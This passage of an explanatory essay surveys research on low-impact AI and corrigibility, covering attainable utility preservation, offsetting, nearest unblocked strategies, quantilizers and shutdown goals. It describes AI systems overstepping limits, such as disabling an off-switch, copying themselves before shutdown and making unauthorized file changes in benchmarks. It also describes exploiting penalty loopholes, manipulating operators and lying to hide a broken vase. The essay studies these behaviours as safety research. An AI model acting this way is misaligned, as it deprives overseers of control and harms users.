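He also thought a cautious AI would overwhelm the people checking it. His ten checkers could look at 440 items a day, only 40 of them in detail. Suppose a plan would cause 10,000 big changes, of which 1 percent, as in Christiano's example, are important. An AI with only this average to go on cannot put the important changes first, so a day of checking would find about four of the hundred. But a hand-written impact measure would not shorten the list. Yudkowsky's fallback of ranking effects by size has the same weakness unless large effects are few or the dangerous ones are among the very largest.

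Christiano allowed that they might not disagree about what the eventual agent would look like, and he accepted that even a learned measure deserved some thought about how it would generalize. The main question is whether people can rely on an AI's predictions of what they would object to, in situations unlike its training, when they don't understand the concept behind those predictions. They need a definition of low impact only if they can't rely on the predictions, and such a definition may not exist.

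### Measuring what the agent can still do

The best-known later attempt at a value-free definition gave up on comparing states of the world. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compared what the agent would be able to achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real task. The agent only keeps track of how well it could pursue them:

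- Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, Ø)|
- R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent would expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s and then pursued that goal as well as it could, with later rewards counting for less. R is the reward for the real task, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and Scale(s) is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, Ø). Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each with a Q value of 10 if the agent does nothing now, and an action lowers one to 6 and raises the other to 11. The penalty is 4 + 1 = 5 and the scale is 20. With λ at 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, this reduces the agent's reward for the action by 0.67 × 5/20, or about 0.17.

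Breaking a vase makes every goal that involves vases harder to achieve, so it incurs a large penalty. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, so an agent that hid in a factory to avoid being shut down would be penalized for keeping abilities it would otherwise have lost.

The auxiliary goals don't have to reflect anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and tested the method on small grids, in one of which the agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner on its way to a target. They used 30 random goals by default, but five were enough to make the agent cautious, without anyone specifying what counted as a side effect. The simplest version failed one test by disabling its own off-switch, because it looked only one step ahead and missed most of the delayed effect. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the target. Reaching it ended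 the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equalled the scale and the agent would have received a negative net reward of 1 − λ.

Turner explained the success of random goals by arguing that power helps with almost any goal, so a large gain or loss of power shows up whichever goals one picks. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, suspected that in the real world random goals would mostly concern trivia such as the positions of air molecules. Turner replied that he meant goals defined over the agent's observations, not over the state of the world. The experiments can't settle this, because their designers had already left such trivia out of the grids, which contained only things like crates, vases and people. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting λ as the agent runs, with statistical guarantees on how often undesirable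 outcomes occur in the long run.

### Vases, doors and good offsetting

At every step, attainable utility preservation compares acting with not acting from the current state onward. Turner and colleagues chose this baseline to prevent offsetting. For example, a robot might earn a reward for saving a vase from disposal. If it compares the present with a world in which it never acted, it may collect the reward and then throw the vase away, because the vase is gone in that world. If it compares from the current state instead, the baseline includes the rescued vase, so throwing it away counts as a change.

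Krakovna adopted the same baseline in a later version of her method, but she told the podcast AXRP (2021) that she no longer thought it was the right choice, because some offsetting is good. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it, or the wind may knock things over and burglars may get in. Once the door is open, this baseline treats that as the default and penalizes the agent for closing it. Similarly, an agent that builds a nuclear plant should clean up the pollution.

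Krakovna suggested using the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. The designers could reward the robot for as long as the vase stays whole, instead of once for rescuing it. The host, Daniel Filan, asked how that would work for a cure for cancer or the invention of the internet, where the point is what people go on to do. He thought it would be very hard to write all those good consequences into a reward, and Krakovna agreed. The designers could reset the baseline when the task was finished, but she found that "a bit hacky" and thought they might need information about human preferences. Yudkowsky had not solved this problem in 2016 either.

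### The bucket of water

By 2019, Armstrong had concluded that some human preferences were unavoidable. *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that has to wade through a shallow pool. Its quickest route knocks a bucket of water into the pool, and the water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts than the pool.

Whether the robot can undo this depends on what people want from the water. If they care only about the amount, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If they have balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring the water takes a lot of work. If it is from the last bath somebody's beloved husband took before he died, nothing will restore it. The robot can't be safe by avoiding the bucket, because nearly everything it might do is irreversible by the standards of some possible set of preferences. A robot that followed this policy consistently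 would do nothing.

One commenter thought that attainable utilities might get the answer right without knowing human preferences. An expensive mixture of salts is useful for more goals and costs more to remake, so spilling it would be penalized more. This argument works for the industrial process but not for the bath water, which anyone could cheaply replace with water that looks the same.

Yudkowsky, however, hoped low impact would prevent worse disasters than spilt bath water. The aliens in his thought experiment could overlook the spill and still devise a measure that kept humanity alive. Armstrong's example shows that a value-free measure will miss some of the side effects people mind, but not that it would miss a catastrophe.

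### Objective, safe and useful

In 2018, commenting on Turner's early work, alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued that it is hard for an impact measure to be objective (not dependent on human values), safe (preventing every catastrophe) and useful (still letting the AI do worthwhile things) at once. Safety without usefulness is easy to achieve with a prohibitive penalty on everything except inaction.

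Shah's example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. People could have valued human superiority at games so highly that AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A measure that ignores values has to treat the program the same way whether or not people have that value. Turner answered that AlphaGo's objective impact is arguably minuscule. That is true, but it means a tiny physical change would be a disaster in Shah's imaginary world, so the premise that disasters are always big would be false there. The example is less worrying for actual people, whose extinction would be a very big change. Shah admitted he had not proved his claim, and Turner urged caution because similar predictions about impact measures had turned out wrong.

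In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued that people find an event impactful when it changes their ability to get what they want. A reader objected that an AI would then need a detailed understanding of human values to recognize a high-impact action. Turner replied that his theory described human judgements and was not a design for an agent. He said the agent only had to lack reasons to take power from people, which he believed would require no value learning. He later conceded that the formalisms were not "quite right enough to use as an explicit objective".

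On AXRP, Krakovna agreed with Shah that a measure both useful and independent of human values is probably impossible. But she didn't think it needed to be independent. Designers could build human preferences into how the measure represents the world or how it weights different options. She was unsure whether this would be any easier than learning human values in general, though a separate low-impact term might at least make the AI's goals easier to interpret. In her reply to Armstrong's bucket example, she had said that an impact measure should need less information about human preferences than general value learning does. Armstrong fully agreed, arguing that people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact, so the AI needs only part of those values. This is a weaker form of Yudkowsky's hope, in which "big change" is simpler than "bad change" but still depends partly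 on human values.

### Side effects in current models

Current practice is closer to Christiano's proposal than to a formula. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes how models should fill in details that a user leaves out "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, adds that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions run out. Models don't yet do this reliably. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave leading coding agents 150 harmless requests. On average, the agents completed 95 percent of them, but only 37 percent without causing a particular harm, such as emptying a file that the user had only wanted copied into another. Chen and colleagues had selected requests that led weaker models to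 cause harm, so the 37 percent is not an everyday rate. In the office tasks of *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 models made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of runs, judged against explicit lists of what each request permitted. Both results show that an AI can understand a task well enough to finish it and still misjudge what the user would mind, which is a problem for Christiano's side. But the tasks involve ordinary files, emails and calendars, so they barely test Yudkowsky's fear about options unlike anything in training, and they don't show that an explicit impact measure would have done better.

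## Loopholes in the penalty, and the link to corrigibility

An agent that searches for high-scoring plans may also find effects that its impact measure fails to count, whether people wrote the measure by hand or trained it. Yudkowsky called the general pattern the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an agent that ranks plan X highest. Its programmers object and add a penalty P, which they believe covers X and everything like it. The agent may then choose X′, the plan most similar to X that does not trigger P, because whatever made X score well probably makes X′ score well too.

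Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for that, so it plans to use cocaine. They ban the known drugs, and it considers inventing a new one. They ban forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it considers building a separate machine to do it, then paying humans to do it, then advertising heroin. After one more ban it goes back to helping with the garbage, and the problem seems solved. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates, the programmers can no longer edit it.

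Arbital expects this under three conditions. The AI chooses plans by their consequences, or by some other search that can find a similar plan when the best one is blocked. The domain is rich, meaning it has too many similar plans for anyone to be sure of describing them all. The AI has no complete specification of what people value. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, because programmers who penalize a player for taking the centre can check every other square and confirm that none plays the same role. Chess is too big for such a check, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching its criterion for good play.

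The organizers of a naval wargame had a similar problem in the early 1980s, when Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets in which warships served as fuel tenders and swapped places with damaged ships at the front. The organizers changed the rules to slow the swaps, but Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they removed, including one that let a damaged ship sink itself to keep the fleet agile.

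### Whether a general penalty does better

Yudkowsky turned to low impact partly to avoid this kind of patching, and a penalty on change in general has an advantage over a list of bans. A plan just outside a ban keeps its full score. But if a penalty grows smoothly with the amount of change, a plan very similar to a destructive one receives nearly the same penalty. A small adjustment to the plan then helps the agent only if it shifts the damage to something the measure doesn't count.

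Suppose a careful pour fills the cauldron with probability 0.99, and flooding the workshop raises this to 0.999. With penalties of 0.01 and 0.5 subtracted, the pour scores 0.98 and the flood 0.499. If the measure covers only the workshop, though, a plan that drains the extra water into a neighbour's cellar might keep the 0.999 probability with a penalty of only 0.01. It would score 0.989, so the agent would ruin the cellar to gain 0.009. Arbital notes that the more a perfect measure would hamper an AI, the more reason the AI has to look for loopholes in an imperfect one.

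A more capable agent finds more loopholes in the penalty. Taylor and colleagues compare this to a program that learns to play video games by maximizing its score. If the program discovers a glitch that produces huge scores, it exploits the glitch and ignores the rest of the game, so getting better at learning can make it worse at playing the way its programmers intended.

An impact penalty avoids the third of Arbital's conditions because it requires a complete specification of change rather than of value. With such a specification, low impact would be as well defined as winning at chess, and there would be no nearby gap to exploit. The formulas proposed so far fall short of this, since several allow stasis and offsetting. A general penalty probably leaves fewer gaps than a list of bans, but one gap can be enough for a catastrophe.

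### Christiano's and Armstrong's replies

Christiano found Arbital's reasoning basically sensible but took it as an argument against maximizing any explicit goal. He doubted that anyone would build a system to maximize X with an ad hoc penalty for bad solutions, because that approach "looks totally doomed". He thought that if people can't define what they want, they need a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. In the alternative he described in the comments on Yudkowsky's list of open subproblems, the AI would take "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of, and a human would reject plans with huge side effects.

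Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano disagreed about whether advanced agents would choose by consequences or "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He expected approval-based agents to do this too once someone worked out their design in more detail. If he was right, such an agent could look for plans that only seem acceptable. Christiano had raised the same worry about smarter agents in the comments on *Low impact*, where he described plans partly optimized to appear low-impact.

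Armstrong thought an AI might learn from the patches. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase. Its programmers tell it not to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and then a red one after the next patch. Armstrong proposed that the robot should learn what these patches have in common and stop breaking vases of any color. He hoped that enough varied patches would let an AI infer quite different restrictions, such as not imprisoning small children. He was unsure whether it would instead learn to manipulate the humans who write the patches.

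A commenter pointed out that Armstrong's proposal works when the intended rule is simpler. For example, "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". But if people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get people to press the button" may be simpler than what they meant. The proposal therefore needs low impact to have the simple core that Yudkowsky hoped for.

The concern is still raised about AIs that don't have a single explicit goal. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* considers AIs that follow some rules regardless of consequences. It acknowledges that such an AI, if it has even some long-term goals, might still find a nearest unblocked strategy that its rules allow.

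### Trying less hard

A small flaw in an impact measure becomes more dangerous when an agent works as hard as it can to lower its score. Taylor and colleagues imagine an agent that uses all its resources to keep bystanders from noticing it as it goes about its daily tasks. People who notice an AI may change what they do, which could add to its measured impact.

This is why the MIRI agenda follows impact measures with mild optimization, pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping. *Soft optimizer*, Arbital's article on the idea, describes an agent that paints one car pink, gets its impact fairly low and doesn't try to improve the twentieth decimal place. Such an agent is less likely to reach the strange extremes where a slightly flawed measure fails. But mildness, like the broomstick's 95 percent cutoff, doesn't rule out destructive plans. Arbital also warns designers not to tolerate known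 flaws in the impact measure just because the agent is mild.

Game designers already limit how far ahead a computer opponent searches, so that people enjoy playing against it. Limiting how hard an agent optimizes is more difficult in general. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that it was unclear how to penalize excessive optimization because it was unclear how to measure optimization.

An agent that accepts any plan above a cutoff is not reliably mild, because it may accept a plan to replace itself with a maximizer. Taylor proposed a quantilizer instead, which picks at random from the best few percent of the outcomes that might follow from a default. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely plans, and the top-scoring one exploits a flaw in the impact measure. A maximizer always picks that plan, while a quantilizer choosing from the top 1 percent picks it one time in a hundred. That is a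 big improvement, but the chance of picking it at least once in a hundred such choices is still about 63 percent.

The main reason Arbital gives for interest in quantilizers is that a quantilizer, unlike an agent with a cutoff, is not indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a maximizer. One drawback is that a quantilizer would tend to fail to reach good long-run outcomes if they are very unlikely by default. Arbital suggests that impact measures probably have a similar problem, because a very good future would also be a very large change.

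### What it means to stop

Low impact is also part of corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let its operators correct, stop or modify it. Designers of an AI with an off-switch still have to define a safe stop, although the switch seems to make an impact measure less necessary.

One approach is to give the AI a new goal when someone presses the shutdown button. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* calls finding such a goal a special case of low impact that probably looks easier than it is. If the goal is to maximise the probability of staying switched off, the AI might first build another agent that takes over all the matter in the universe to prevent anyone from reactivating the original AI. Giving every outcome the same score doesn't help either, because nothing would then favour harmless behaviour, and the AI's internal processes might carry on in some coherent and harmful way.

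Arbital adds conditions that rule out a rock as a solution. The goal must make an agent switch itself off and do nothing else, even if the same agent would make paperclips when given a paperclip goal. The goal must also work when the agent can bring about any possible outcome. One reader suggested a goal that the AI fully satisfies once it is more than 99.999 percent likely to run a switch-off routine, but noticed that the AI might copy itself first.

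*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) is more optimistic. It proposes AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, with barriers to shutdown that people remove when the AI has finished a useful task. It argues that shutdown is easier to define than the plausible alternatives. That may be true, but it doesn't address the concern raised on Arbital about what a powerful agent would do to make sure the shutdown happened and lasted.

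Even a perfect shutdown would not stop machines the AI has already made. If it has started painting a car with self-replicating nanomachines, they may continue after it switches off. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky (2016) required the AI to prepare for this by building the nanomachines so that one instruction makes all of them, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves. He defined an abortable plan as one in which the part already carried out and the abort that follows should together have minimum impact on the world.

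This definition depends on the impact measure, so it shares the measure's faults. Suppose operators press the button when half the cars are pink. If the measure compares the result with what would have happened had the AI never acted, the lowest-impact abort might strip the paint off the finished cars. If the AI were halfway through distributing a cancer cure, the abort might undo the patients' recoveries. People want an abort to cancel some of what the AI has done and leave the rest, which brings back the earlier problem of telling good offsetting from bad.

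### Steering the programmers

An agent that minimizes its impact across several tasks also has a reason to steer its operators towards less disruptive requests. The operators could still give orders and press the off-switch, but the agent would be selecting which orders they gave.

One remedy is to give each stage of a job to a separate copy of the AI that considers nothing beyond its own stage. This would remove the incentive to influence later requests, but some tasks may not divide into short stages. Yudkowsky later recommended this approach where the work allows, along with a separate component to check for long-range effects. That component would only answer yes or no, and the planner would not use its answers to improve a plan.

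Another possibility is to treat manipulation as a kind of impact. A commenter on *Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024) argued that an AI that avoids drastic and permanent effects would also avoid manipulating its programmers. Another commenter asked how anyone could tell, by looking at the physical universe in 100 years, whether a person was manipulated in 2032. A few words can change someone's decision while moving hardly any matter. The reply conceded that people did not yet have the right tools to make an AI's actions low-impact and reversible.

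### Successors and subagents

A careful AI could also build a careless one. According to Arbital, this is a smaller problem for low impact than for mild optimization. If the impact penalty is in the agent's utility function, the agent counts the effects of any successor it builds and has a reason to make it careful too. The main exception Arbital identifies is Armstrong's pair of backup AGIs.

If the agent's restraint comes from how it searches for plans, a successor it builds may not share that restraint. Arbital compares this to a very capable but lazy person who builds an AGI because that is easier than doing the work. Building a maximizer might take so little effort that it counts as a mild solution, so a usable definition of mildness has to include the optimization done by whatever the agent creates.

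*Simplifying Corrigibility* classes building another AI that resists shutdown as a failure to avoid catastrophic actions, alongside launching a nuclear war or redirecting an asteroid 1,000 kilometres wide towards Earth. MIRI's 2015 paper on corrigibility, by contrast, included not creating such successors among its basic requirements. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but it affects what an impact measure must prevent. If corrigibility covers only the original AI, the impact measure has to prevent dangerous successors.

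### One property without the other

*Simplifying Corrigibility* reduces corrigibility to not resisting shutdown or modification. On this definition, low impact and corrigibility can each exist without the other. People are often cautious about important decisions but resist having their values changed, so they are sometimes low-impact but not corrigible. A broomstick that floods the workshop but stops as soon as someone tells it to is corrigible without being low-impact.

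*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) also separates shutdownability from low impact. It recommends training agents to have preferences only between possible futures of the same length. Together with some other conditions, this implies that the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to be shut down at any given time. Such an agent has no reason to use resources to delay shutdown, but the condition doesn't restrict what it does to the world while it is running.

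*Simplifying Corrigibility* also claims that low impact is the easier property to put into a goal, because designers can rank outcomes by how much they resemble the starting state and how easily the world could return to it. But ranking by resemblance to the starting state brings back the stasis incentive, and Armstrong's bucket of water shows that reversibility depends on what people care about. Keeping the problems separate is still useful because researchers can make progress on one without first solving the other.

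### The 2022 list

In June 2022, Yudkowsky included low impact in a list of principles for "a Bounded Thing", an AI built to carry out one task or kind of task without destroying the world. The list appeared in an online novel he was co-writing, in which a fictional civilization works out how to build such an AI in an emergency. The low-impact principle is to find a solution with few downstream effects except those tied to almost any non-extreme solution of the task, which is a version of the typicality idea he had doubted on Arbital. The novel says the idea is much easier to name than to express in anything like mathematics, and warns against telling the AI to reduce impact as much as possible.

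The list also calls for a bounded penalty, so that improbable disasters don't dominate the AI's calculations. In the novel's example, hostile aliens are simulating the AI and threaten to give its output a huge impact unless it influences its operators in some way.

In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, Yudkowsky (2022) challenged readers to write a better list of principles. He said that, as far as he knew, he had invented every principle of this kind, including low impact, except quantilization and myopia. But Armstrong's "reduced impact" proposals date from 2012, and Yudkowsky criticized them that year. Yudkowsky may have had the idea first, but it is doubtful that he published it first. He allowed for rival claims in the same post and attached little importance to them, because such ideas had always seemed to him easier to propose than to solve.

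Christiano thought such a list approached the question at the wrong level. He was more interested in what makes a system corrigible, and gave the example of an AI that breaks a vase while cleaning. It could tell the owner, clean up silently, hide the evidence badly, or buy a replacement and lie convincingly. The owner would rate the first three progressively lower, but might rate the last one highest because the deception succeeds. Christiano saw a natural gap between the honest behaviour and the successful deception.

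One commenter suggested that some versions of low impact would make the deception harder to reach, since an elaborate cover-up may require complicated changes to the world, but added that this effect was not robust. Replacing the vase, however, brings the room closer to its original state, and an owner who suspects nothing behaves as before. Under some measures, a good cover-up would therefore have less impact than a confession.

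### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a MIRI researcher working independently on this project, treated low impact as a consequence of corrigibility rather than a separate requirement. In *0. CAST* (2024), he argued that corrigibility is a single, fairly simple property that gives rise to obedience, conservatism, openness and low impact. "CAST" stands for "corrigibility as singular target", meaning that developers would train an AI to be corrigible and give it no other final goal. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe the aim as empowering designated people to guide, correct and control the AI.

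If Harms is right, nobody has to define impact separately. An AI that wants to keep its operators in control would avoid large side effects they hadn't asked for, but would permit the wanted consequences of a cancer cure because they had asked for the cure. Yudkowsky's fictional civilization considered a similar idea, an AI that understands corrigibility well enough to supply principles its makers forgot, but thought it too deep and too hard to pin down for an AI built in a hurry.

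A reader of Harms's work wanted low impact as an additional safeguard in case the training target was slightly wrong. Supporters of CAST reply that other goals can give an AI reasons to resist correction. The reader's worry gained some support when Harms found that his mathematical measure of corrigibility had, in his words, "failed catastrophically", because an agent that maximized it would have had a reason to take over the Earth. Harms still thought much of the general approach was worthwhile. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said essentially no one had tested it in practice, so there was little evidence that low impact would follow from corrigibility in a trained system.

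### A ranked list with an impact term

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, kept low impact as a separate part of the goal. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five scores:

- U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

In order of weight, the scores reward deferring to a human, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The impact score adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that can't observe everything:

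- U₄ = −(1/k) Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Each uᵢ is one of k auxiliary measures, and E_b and E_b′ are its expected values before and after the action. With two measures, if the action lowers the expected value of one from 1 to 0.9 and leaves the other unchanged, U₄ is −0.05. Unpredictable disturbances largely cancel, as they do in Armstrong's method.

Nayebi first considers a single round in which the agent can act immediately, wait for permission or switch itself off. If the gaps between the weights are large enough, the best policy always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and has an impact penalty of zero. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can. Almost any real task changes something, so for the penalty to be zero, the auxiliary measures must ignore harmless changes while still detecting dangerous ones, which is the original problem of defining impact.

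A second theorem covers several rounds and agents that create other agents, provided the new agents inherit the same five scores. It gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation when the learned scores are slightly wrong. However, it applies only to very short-sighted agents, because it requires each safety margin to exceed 2Bₘₐₓγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on a reward one round later and Bₘₐₓ is the largest total reward in a round. The margin for low impact is less than α₄, while Bₘₐₓ is more than four times α₄, so γ must be below 1/9.

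Nayebi also proved that no program can decide, for every agent an attacker might have altered, whether it will ever violate corrigibility, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible. For agents that keep their five scores, Nayebi argues that the remaining problem is the ordinary machine-learning one of estimating those scores accurately. But the theorem about these agents assumes that the learned total is close to the true one in every possible history, including the unusual plans an optimizer might search for. An error in the impact score for one such plan could make that plan a nearest unblocked strategy.
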